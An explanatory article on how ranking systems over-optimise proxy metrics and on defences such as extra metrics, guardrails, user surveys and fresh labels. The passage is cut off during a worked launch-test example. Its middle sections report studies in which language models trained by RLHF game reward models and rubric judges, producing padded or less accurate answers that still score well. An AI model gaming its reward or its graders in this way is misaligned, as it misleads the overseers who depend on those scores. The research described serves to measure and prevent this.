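# Guarding ranking systems against metric over-optimisation: wider sets of metrics compared with direct user studies

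## What does it mean to over-optimise a metric, and what are the defences?

A ranking system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order. Search engines rank web pages, YouTube ranks videos, and Facebook and LinkedIn rank the posts in a feed. A system that picks items without a query is usually called a recommender. The builders want people to find the results useful or enjoyable and to come back, but server logs don't record usefulness or enjoyment. So they use a *proxy metric*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for a *target outcome* that is hard to measure. Clicks, for example, stand in for satisfaction. *Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy so far that the target outcome stops improving or gets worse.

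### How a ranking system works

Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. When someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate items, and for each one its models estimate how likely this particular user is to take each action. A formula called the *value function* then turns those estimates into one number per item, usually by a weighted sum:

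score = w₁ × pClick + w₂ × pLike + w₃ × pComment

Here pClick is the estimated probability of a click, and w₁ is the weight that the firm puts on clicks. The system sorts by the score and shows the top of the list. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. It also reports that the industry has no agreed way to find the weights that would keep users longest.

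Engineers change the models and weights all the time, and they try out each change in an A/B test, which compares a random group of users who get the new version with another random group who keep the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a similar workshop with 26 experts, estimates that any platform with over 10 million monthly users runs 10,000 to 100,000 or more of these experiments a year, each typically lasting three days to three months. Teams judge whether a test succeeded by a single metric, the *overall evaluation criterion*, or OEC. They tend to launch versions that win on it, although the experts agreed that teams also weigh other costs and benefits.

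So the proxy is optimised twice, first when the ranker picks the items with the highest scores, and again when the firm picks the rankers with the best test results.

Suppose a local news app has one free slot and two headlines for the same story about bus timetables. Out of 100 people who see the plain headline, 10 click, and 8 of those are glad they did. Out of 100 who see "You won't believe what the council did to your bus", 20 click and 5 are glad. A value function based only on predicted clicks scores the headlines 0.10 and 0.20, so the clickbait gets the slot. For every 100 people, this doubles the clicks but reduces the number of satisfied readers from 8 to 5 and increases the number of annoyed ones from 2 to 15.

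The app could add predicted likes to the formula. Suppose 4% of the people who see the plain headline go on to like the story, compared with 3% of those who see the clickbait. With a weight of 5 on likes, the plain headline scores 0.30 and the clickbait scores 0.35, so the clickbait still ranks higher. With a weight of 15, the scores are 0.70 and 0.65, and the plain headline ranks higher. The effect of adding a second signal therefore depends on its weight, and whoever chooses that weight needs evidence to base it on.

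The clickbait would have passed a one-week test with clicks as the OEC, because annoyed readers take a while to leave. Facebook ran a similar experiment, giving a random group of users a ranking function with fewer quality terms. The most important missing terms were those against clickbait and "ad farm" pages. According to leaked company documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, these users' views were up by about 0.4% after a month. A later published account reported that after two years their overall activity was lower than other users'. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought such reversals were rare in general, but named changes to content-quality signals as one of the few exceptions.

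### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Over-optimising a metric is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had targeted quantities that had a stable relation to inflation, and in most cases the relation broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

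Neither wording explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary error. In the simplest model, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise, so an item with a very high M probably has both a high G and some lucky noise. If G and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, an item that scores 3 points above average on M is expected to be only 1.5 points above average on G. A feed that shows the ten videos with the highest predicted watch time will be full of videos whose watch time the model overestimated. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

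Regressional error is also fairly mild, at least in that model. The top ten videos are still better than average, just by less than their scores suggest. This is one reason the post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional error hardly seems to be what the original law was about. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how mild it is depends on how the errors are distributed. The paper distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between metric and goal among the top-scoring items fades very slowly. If they follow a power law (most of them small, a few enormous) and have a thicker tail than the goal, that correlation can turn negative, so that higher-scoring items tend to be worse.

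El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that a metric correlated with the goal at 0.9 should not be used to select more narrowly than about the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows ten posts out of a thousand candidates selects the top 1%. Whether a real ranker's errors have such tails is an empirical question, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a recommender and its users may produce them.

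In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among evenings of ten minutes to an hour, more viewing may well go with more enjoyment. But a system that keeps raising watch time will eventually have someone watching until four in the morning, and we cannot tell from data on ordinary evenings what that extra time is worth. The model may have been too simple all along, like a straight line fitted to the gentle part of a curve, or the relation itself may change past some threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

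*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the metric, or on something that feeds it, and the action fails to carry through to the goal. A video site that makes the next video start by itself will record more watch time whether or not anybody enjoys the evening more. A related case appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how language models learn from a scoring model. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scorer may learn to reward length, and selection by that scorer then yields longer answers that are no better. A search engine that favours long pages would have the same trouble. (By Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter sorting, picking long pages out of an existing pool is still regressional or extremal. The causal kind starts when somebody pads the pages.)

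The people who over-optimise a metric are often third parties. In *adversarial* Goodhart, they learn what the metric rewards and supply it to serve their own goals. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019, since leaked, looked at the most popular American pages and groups built around an identity, such as African American or Christian ones. Administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them, and their main tactic was to repost copied content that had already drawn high engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report the case, and Jeff Allen, who did the analysis, is one of the co-authors.

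The mechanisms often occur together. A clickbait headline may rise at first because the click model overrates it, and a month later half the publishers on the platform may be writing headlines that way. Manheim and Garrabrant model only a single metric and say in a footnote that several metrics together follow "similar dynamics", which gives little reason to expect that a longer list of metrics will solve the problem.

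### Four levels at which a metric can be an objective

Saying that a platform "maximises engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective. One relies on a *holdout group*, a set of users whom the firm keeps on an older version for months or years to measure the long-run effect of its changes.

| Level | What it steers | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
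| Company goal | Targets for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | Team targets over 6 to 12 months, by comparison with a holdout group | Change in views, daily active users and quality |
| Launch test | Whether to launch a feature, usually after one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality |
| Value function | The order of items on the screen | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

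"Quality" here means a score an item gets regardless of who is looking at it, such as a spam or toxicity score. Daily active users measures *retention*, which is whether and how often people come back.

Clicks occupy the two lower rows and daily active users the two upper ones, so teams choose features on one kind of evidence and are judged on another. To connect the two, firms use a *surrogate*, a short-run measure that predicts a long-run effect. In Sigerson and colleagues' account, the standard problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect daily active users over six months. The simplest solution is an *autosurrogate*, the short-run value of the long-run metric itself, which here is daily active users during the first week.

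Quality appears in all four rows, with a different role in each. In the value function, it is a target that the ranker optimises on every screen. In a launch test, it can serve as a check on a change made to increase clicks. That check loses part of its independence when the ranker already optimises the same score, because the ranker and the test then share the score's blind spots.

In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. This looks like a real improvement, but watch time was still a proxy. Google defended it on the ground that more viewing signals happier viewers. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, later argued that watch time favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that all other media lie will keep watching YouTube. His insider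 account is not experimental evidence, but the mechanism seems plausible.

### Two families of defence

One family widens the set of metrics. The news app might put likes into its value function beside clicks, which makes a combined target. It might launch a change only if reports of misleading headlines rise by no more than, say, 1%. That is a *guardrail metric*: nobody tries to improve it, but it must not get worse past a set limit. It might watch how many readers close a story within five seconds, because that number should climb if headlines are winning clicks by deception. This is a *counter-metric*, paired with the main metric as a tell-tale for gaming. Or it might pick some outcome, perhaps subscription renewals, and keep it away from everyone who trains the models, tunes the weights or decides on launches, so that it can later test their work. That is a *held-out metric*. (The name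 invites confusion with a holdout group, which consists of people.)

The other family of defences involves asking or observing people directly. *User study* here covers surveys, laboratory tasks, standing panels and expert testers. In an *item-level survey*, users answer a question about one item, such as whether a video was worth their time. A *user-level survey* concerns their overall experience or attitude. Few users receive a survey, so many platforms train a *survey-prediction model* to estimate how people would answer about items they weren't asked about. If a platform uses those estimates in its value function, the user study has become another metric, and the two families overlap.

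The data scientist Rachel Thomas made an early proposal to combine both families of defence. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, recommended using many metrics alongside first-person accounts and close involvement of domain experts. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, turned the recommendation into a framework, and the journal version of the same title, Thomas and Uminsky (2022), added external audits of algorithms. The final framework combines a slate of metrics, external audits, qualitative accounts, and a say for the people the system affects most.

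The argument for using a slate of metrics is that several are harder to game at once than one. Thomas and Uminsky take this from a management article by Andrew Likierman, whose example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work and client service. Thomas and Uminsky give no figures on whether the lawyers' behaviour changed, so the example illustrates the idea but does not test it.

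Thomas and Uminsky's case for asking people is better supported, though the best evidence comes from outside ranking. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances, and others reclassified stretchers in hallways as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Surveys have errors too, including faulty memory, but memory alone is unlikely to explain a 21-point gap, and the official figures did not reveal it. Thomas and Uminsky also cite the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can list in advance everything users will experience, so nobody can choose in advance the metrics that would capture it.

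Firms cannot fully follow their advice to avoid reducing the slate of metrics to a single score, because a ranker needs one number per item to sort a list, and an OEC is a single number by definition. Firms can still keep the metrics separate at other levels, as guardrails on launches or as readings from a holdout group, where a person can examine conflicting results and consider why they conflict.

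### Which outcome counts as the truth

All of this presupposes a target outcome, and people in the field do not agree on what it is.

The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop all agreed that platforms put long-term business outcomes first, and by this firms usually mean retention. Retention is arguably a measure of value to the user as well, since people repeatedly choose to come back and spend their time. This argument is weaker when the choice is less free. Thomas and Uminsky quote the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares recommendation algorithms to a school cafeteria that keeps serving children more of the sugar, fat and salt they like. Such a cafeteria would have high retention even though the food is unhealthy. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) describes a conflict of interest in which operators gain from keeping users engaged whether or not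 that serves the users in the long term.

Survey researchers usually mean stated preference, which is what people say they want or say was worth their time. People's behaviour can differ from it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Stated preference is also an imperfect measure, because answers shift with the wording of the question and people may report the tastes they wish they had.

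Neither of these is welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Someone can return daily to an app that makes them miserable, or sincerely rate a misleading post as informative. Carvalho doubts that anyone can define utility even for one person without regularly getting feedback and revising the definition, and thinks defining it for a whole society is harder still because people's goals conflict.

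The choice of standard decides what counts as over-optimisation. Suppose the 15 annoyed readers of the bus story all open the app again the next morning. Judged by retention, the clickbait did no damage, but in a survey 15 readers would say they were unhappy and 5 would say they were happy. Whether it harmed readers' welfare is unknown, and may remain so because such effects are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which takes a very large sample to detect. They also warn that null results don't prove platforms have no effect, because an experiment on individual users misses other effects, such as how publishers respond to the ranking.

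## Does adding metrics to the target make it harder to over-optimise?

Several metrics are harder to game than one only to the extent that they go wrong on different items. Adding metrics to the value function gives little protection if the same clickbait headline scores well on all of them, or if none of them measures what users are losing.

### Averaging cancels only the errors that differ

Suppose a platform averages k proxies, each equal to an item's true value plus an error. Every error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. At r = 0 the metrics go wrong independently, and at r = 1 they go wrong together. The variance of the sum of the errors contains k terms of size s² (each error with itself) and k(k − 1) terms of size rs² (each error with each other one). An average divides the sum by k, which divides the variance by k², so

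error variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

Increasing the number of metrics, k, shrinks (1 − r)/k but doesn't change r, the correlation between the metrics' errors. With r = 0.6, an average of a million metrics would still have 60% of the error variance of a single metric.

In a simple example, a feed has 1,000 candidate posts and shows the one with the highest average score across its proxies. The posts' true values follow a bell curve with variance 1, and each proxy adds a bell-curve error that also has variance 1. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so with a perfect metric, the chosen post would be worth 3.24. With an imperfect metric, it would be worth 3.24 divided by √(1 + error variance).

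| Proxies averaged | Error correlation r | Error variance | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 4.15 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 4.11 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.97 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 3.40 | 3.09 |

Ten proxies with independent errors close most of the gap between a single proxy and a perfect metric. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.6, ten proxies close only a quarter of the gap, and adding ninety more closes only another 0.03 of it. Two proxies with independent errors do better than all hundred correlated ones.

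The size of r on a real platform has to be measured, but there are reasons to expect it to be high for engagement signals. A headline about the council and your bus that tricks people into clicking may also provoke angry comments, and the models that predict clicks and comments are usually trained on the same logs. When r is high, adding a different kind of evidence helps more than its accuracy alone would suggest. Suppose the platform has ten engagement metrics with r = 0.6 and adds one survey-based score, which is as noisy as any one of the ten but has independent errors. With the best weights (about 39% on the survey score), the winner's true value rises from 2.53 to 2.75. With equal weights on all eleven scores, it rises only to 2.61.

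### Heavy-tailed errors can reverse the gain

Harder selection helps in every row of that table. With a single proxy, picking the best of a million posts instead of the best of a thousand would still raise the true value from 2.29 to about 3.44. This is the mild, regressional case from earlier, in which a fixed share of each extra point of score is luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves that nearly the same is true if the errors stay within narrow limits. Such errors cannot explain why a feed would get worse as its scores improve.

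When a metric's errors follow a power law, strong selection can lose the benefit of mild selection. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse, a post's true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Mild selection works because better posts tend to score higher. But a post can only score 50 if its error is at least 49, and next to an error that large, it hardly matters whether the post is worth 0 or 1. The top-scoring post is then close to a random draw, so its expected value falls back to 0.5, the same as without any selection.

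With exponential errors, whose tails are thinner than a power law's, true value levels off and stays there. If true value has a sufficiently thicker tail than the error, extreme scores come mostly from extremely good items, and the metric becomes more reliable at the top. Selection can do worse than a random draw only if the errors depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the worst items have the thickest error tails, so hard selection drives the expected value down without limit. Outrage bait might fit that description, though that is a guess.

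Averaging proxies gives only partial protection against power-law errors. The average has a power-law tail with the same exponent as the individual errors, because one enormous error can raise the whole average. With the exponent that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots (3.5), averaging ten independent proxies makes a very large overestimate about thirty times rarer, but a big enough pool of candidates will still contain one. Scoring each item by its *lowest* proxy works much better against such errors, because an item is then overrated only if every proxy overrates it. If two independent proxies each overrate one item in a thousand, both overrate the same item about once in a million. Using a metric to veto launches follows a similar logic. None of these methods helps against errors that all the proxies share.

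### A missing attribute stays missing

An error shared by all the metrics may come from something none of them measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, where limited resources force trade-offs between them, and an optimiser pursuing a proxy that depends on only some of those attributes. The paper gives conditions under which optimising any such proxy for long enough drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

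Suppose the news app's staff have 12 hours a day to divide among headlines, speed and fact-checking, and readers value all three. Clicks depend only on the headlines, so a newsroom that maximises clicks spends all 12 hours on them. Management then adds a metric for speed, and the newsroom spends 6 hours on headlines and 6 on speed. Fact-checking still gets no time, and would get none even with a hundred more metrics for headlines and speed, until management added a metric for accuracy.

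How bad this is depends on the formula assumed for the readers' value. If it is the sum of the logarithms of the three amounts of time, the value falls without limit as fact-checking approaches zero, and the speed metric cannot prevent that. If it is the sum of the square roots, an even split gives a value of 6.0, headlines alone give 3.5, and headlines plus speed give 4.9. Adding the speed metric then recovers more than half of the loss, even though the list of metrics is still incomplete. The claim that extra metrics don't help while the exploited attribute is missing is therefore strongest where the optimisation has no stopping point and neglecting that attribute can do unlimited damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who can revise the proxy over time can do better, which is relevant to the relabelling experiments below.

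The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) reached a related conclusion about pay much earlier. Their *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* considers an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. Teachers paid by test results, for example, may neglect whatever the test leaves out. The employer can then do best by weakening the incentive, or even paying a flat wage. The equivalent for a ranking system would be to optimise the score less hard, an option that people debating which metrics to include tend to overlook.

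Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, give a theoretical example for recommenders in which the missing attribute is how *much* people like something. At each step the system shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have about the same value for everyone, while niche items have high value for a small fraction of users and negative value for the rest. Engagement measures only whether the user picks something. When the fraction of users who like niche items is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item.

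Besbes and colleagues compare it with a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item, watches what the user picks, and returns to popular items if the user doesn't seem to be an enthusiast. For a platform that puts a high weight on the future (a discount factor of 0.99), the exploring policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53%. These results depend on an extreme assumption in the model that, if one user in a hundred is an enthusiast, niche items are worth 99 to that user and popular items are worth 1. With less stylised distributions of taste, they still find in simulations that exploring can raise utility a lot while reducing engagement only slightly. This remedy is unusual because it adds no metric, and instead the system learns more from the same signal by showing a wider range of items.

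### Experiments with a scorer that stands for the truth

Nobody can directly measure the true value of a feed on a real platform, so researchers who want to observe over-optimisation mostly study language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns from the comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model does the same job as a feed's value function and has the same weakness, because it is also a proxy.

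Asking people at every stage of training would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller proxy reward models learned from most of those labels, and the gold model then graded what came out when the researchers optimised for a proxy. One way to optimise was *best-of-n*: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, much as a ranker does with candidate posts. For this method the gold score followed

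gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from those of the original model, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. Since bell-curve noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* puts the fall down mainly to extremal Goodhart: the answers had become unlike those that the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies and more labels reduced the damage.

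That experiment optimised one proxy at a time. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a similar gold scorer with an *ensemble* of five reward models. They compared three ways to combine the five models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human labellers often disagree at about that rate.

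With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty showed no over-optimisation, with or without the flipped labels. The plain mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. All three rules did better than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but stopping it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty could be a twentieth of the size needed with a single reward model, where the larger penalty noticeably hurt performance. Going from four reward models to five made little difference.

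Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five scorers disagreed during training. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the disagreement penalty. Training on the mean had shifted the model towards answers that some scorers overrated. This fits the arithmetic for heavy-tailed errors and suggests that how a platform combines its metrics can matter as much as how many it has. Of these methods, the mean is the closest to a value function's weighted sum.

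The five scorers shared the same training data and differed only in random details of training, so an error they all learned from the data would produce no disagreement and no penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found this limit in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the earliest stage of training, but some forms of gaming survived because every member made similar mistakes.

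An ensemble contains several estimates of one quantity, whereas a value function adds up estimates of different quantities. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied the second case, using a reward that combined separate models for different aspects of quality. Raising any component past a certain point was associated with worse results, and that point depended partly on how the components were correlated. So a designer cannot find a safe limit for each metric separately and then add the metrics up. The paper's method lets the weights change during training so that each component stays within its useful range.

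### Dozens of criteria instead of one score

These experiments are a few years old, and much of the recent work concerns *rubrics*. A rubric is a checklist written for a single prompt, such as a list of what a good answer to a medical question should contain. A second language model, the judge, checks each item, and the weighted share of items satisfied becomes the reward. This is probably the closest experimental equivalent to a value function with many terms, and in 2026 several groups found that models over-optimise rubric rewards too.

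Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes, one of which is that the judge makes mistakes. They trained a language model against either a weak or a strong judge and had three frontier models regrade the answers. With the weak judge, the share of newly won credits that all three graders rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. This suggests that a second automated judge may not make independent errors.

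The other cause is that the rubric leaves things out. After medical training with the strong judge, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same graders without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by about 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or subtly wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between this imbalance and the decline as a correlation, but it looks a lot like the missing-attribute problem.

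*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also attributes over-optimisation to the weighted sum. In a sum, easy points can offset a missed essential, so an answer that omits an urgent referral can recover the marks with minor advice, such as a reminder to drink water. In the paper's medical experiment, the share of the rubric that answers satisfied rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, while their score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model, not clinicians, scored the answers. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

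To test how much summing the scores mattered, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the scores were combined, so that related criteria earned credit as a group or not at all. This recovered a third of the loss, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. A fuller version, which also let certain failures cancel a whole group's credit, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and improved rubric coverage, but remained well below the untrained model's 54.1.

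The researchers also found a way to anticipate the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. A platform could check a value function in a similar way, for example by making a headline more misleading and seeing how the predicted score changes.

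Another remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no single trick would work every time. In their medical run without dropout, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. In the science run without dropout, the stronger judge's score fell further, to 21.5 points below its peak by step 600. Dropping half of the criteria at each step cut that loss to 16.4 points.

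Correlated criteria were a problem here too. If two criteria measure nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same trick. Yang and colleagues got better results when they removed near-duplicates as a block. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. They suggest that the extra weight may have concentrated the pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to game.

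However, dropout hardly changed the peak scores and mostly slowed the decline afterwards. On the science questions, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, while the run with half the criteria dropped averaged 57.4% late in training, so stopping the ordinary run in time would have given a better score than letting the dropout run continue. But knowing when to stop requires an outside measurement. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that judge's own score kept rising until around the end of training, long after the graders' scores had peaked. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a different objection, that remedies applied during training don't fix the faults in the rubric, and proposes repairing the rubric beforehand.

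### Fresh labels or more scorers

A developer can also use *iterated* RLHF, in which labellers judge the newly trained model's answers, a new reward model learns from those judgements, and training starts again. This is meant to limit over-optimisation, since the new reward model has been trained on the strange answers that the old one scored too highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total amount of optimisation into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. Compared with a single round, four rounds therefore gain twice as much as two, and eight rounds gain three times as much as two. On this account, relabelling should not remove regressional error, because the new scorer will have noise of its own.

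*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the closest controlled comparison between adding proxies and asking labellers again. The researchers ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a gold scorer in place of labellers. They used labels from either the latest round or all rounds pooled, and took the reward from the newest reward model, the average of all the models so far, or the lowest of their scores.

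Fresh labels accounted for most of the improvement. Under heavy optimisation, the gold score fell below its starting level in the first round. By the fourth round it stayed positive, even when each reward model was trained only on its own round's labels and so had no more data than the first. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Averaging the old reward models with the new one was not significantly better than using the new one alone. With reward models about twice the size, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling the labels, so old reward models may be more useful when they are better to begin with. Every version after the first round had fresh labels, though, so the experiment measures what extra reward models add to fresh labels, not how well they would work without them.

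Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Starting each round from the original language model gave the best results. When training continued from the previous round's over-optimised model, even a corrected reward often failed to repair it. A platform cannot reset its feed as easily, because by the time it corrects its formula, publishers and users may have adapted to the old one.

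### How far a gold scorer carries over to real users

All of these experiments use a model in place of people to give the gold score, usually a model of the same general kind as the proxy. If both models miss the same errors, the gold score will not reveal the errors that matter most. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives this as a reason why its results might not transfer. It also notes that the gold score measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, and not any gap between the labels and what people want, which can arise when labellers choose answers that merely look right. Both problems would make the experiments understate over-optimisation.

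Whether training appears to have over-optimised a model can depend on the choice of gold scorer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two strong judges compared answers from before and after training without seeing any rubric. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so the same training run was a great success according to the first judge and a clear case of over-optimisation according to the second. On writing tasks, both judges strongly preferred the trained model, so optimising a long checklist doesn't always make answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three graders with human experts and found that the graders agreed with the experts about as well as experts agree with one another. This makes their results easier to trust, although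 the comparison covered individual criteria and not whether an answer is good overall.

The general pattern of the findings probably applies to ranking systems better than the specific numbers do. The mathematics of correlated errors applies to any score that adds up several metrics, and picking ten posts out of a thousand for a feed is close to best-of-n. But β for a language model can't be used to work out how much watch time is too much, and a feed's candidate posts come from publishers who respond to what the ranking rewards.

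Users also change in response to what they see, while a gold scorer stays fixed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a toy recommender and a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. They compared 100,000 versions of the recommender using a metric that matched the user's original tastes exactly but underestimated the drift. Across all the versions, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the metric gave the user a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. Adding ten more metrics that underestimated the drift in the same way would have led to much the same choice.

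## What do guardrail and counter-metrics catch in live experiments?

A firm can also keep an extra metric out of the ranking formula and use it as a guardrail to block bad launches. The guardrail works like the lowest-score rule in the ensemble experiments, because a change that seriously worsens one metric fails however much it improves the others. But it protects users only from harm that the logs record during the test and that one of the included metrics measures.

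### How a launch decision works

Before the test, the team picks the OEC, sets a limit for each guardrail and names the counter-metrics. It should set the limits this early because a team that has seen a promising result can usually find a reason to tolerate some damage. After the A/B test runs, the team compares the planned and actual sizes of the groups. A clear mismatch probably means there is a bug, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) point out in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, drawing on their work at Microsoft. If the sizes look right, the team calculates the difference between the groups on each metric, with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range constructed so that it contains the true effect in 95% of experiments.

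Suppose the local news app tests a ranker that puts more weight on predicted clicks, with 200,000 readers in each group.

| Metric | Role | Rule set in advance | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per reader | OEC | Must rise | +6.0% (5.4 to 6.6) | Pass |
| Sessions per reader | Guardrail | May fall by up to 1% | −0.2% (−0.8 to 0.4) | Pass |
| Page-load time | Guardrail | May rise by up to 2% | +0.8% (0.5 to 1.1) | Pass |
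| Reports of misleading headlines | Guardrail | May rise by up to 5% | +3% (−8 to 14) | Unresolved |
| Share of opened stories closed within five seconds | Counter-metric | Investigate any clear rise | 26%, up from 20% | Warning |

The whole interval is above zero, so pages do load more slowly, but the slowdown is within the 2% that the team agreed to accept. Speed is a natural guardrail for ranking changes because machine-learning models take time to compute. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reports that the travel site Booking.com slowed its pages on purpose to measure the effect. About 30% more delay reduced the share of visitors who booked by about 0.5%.

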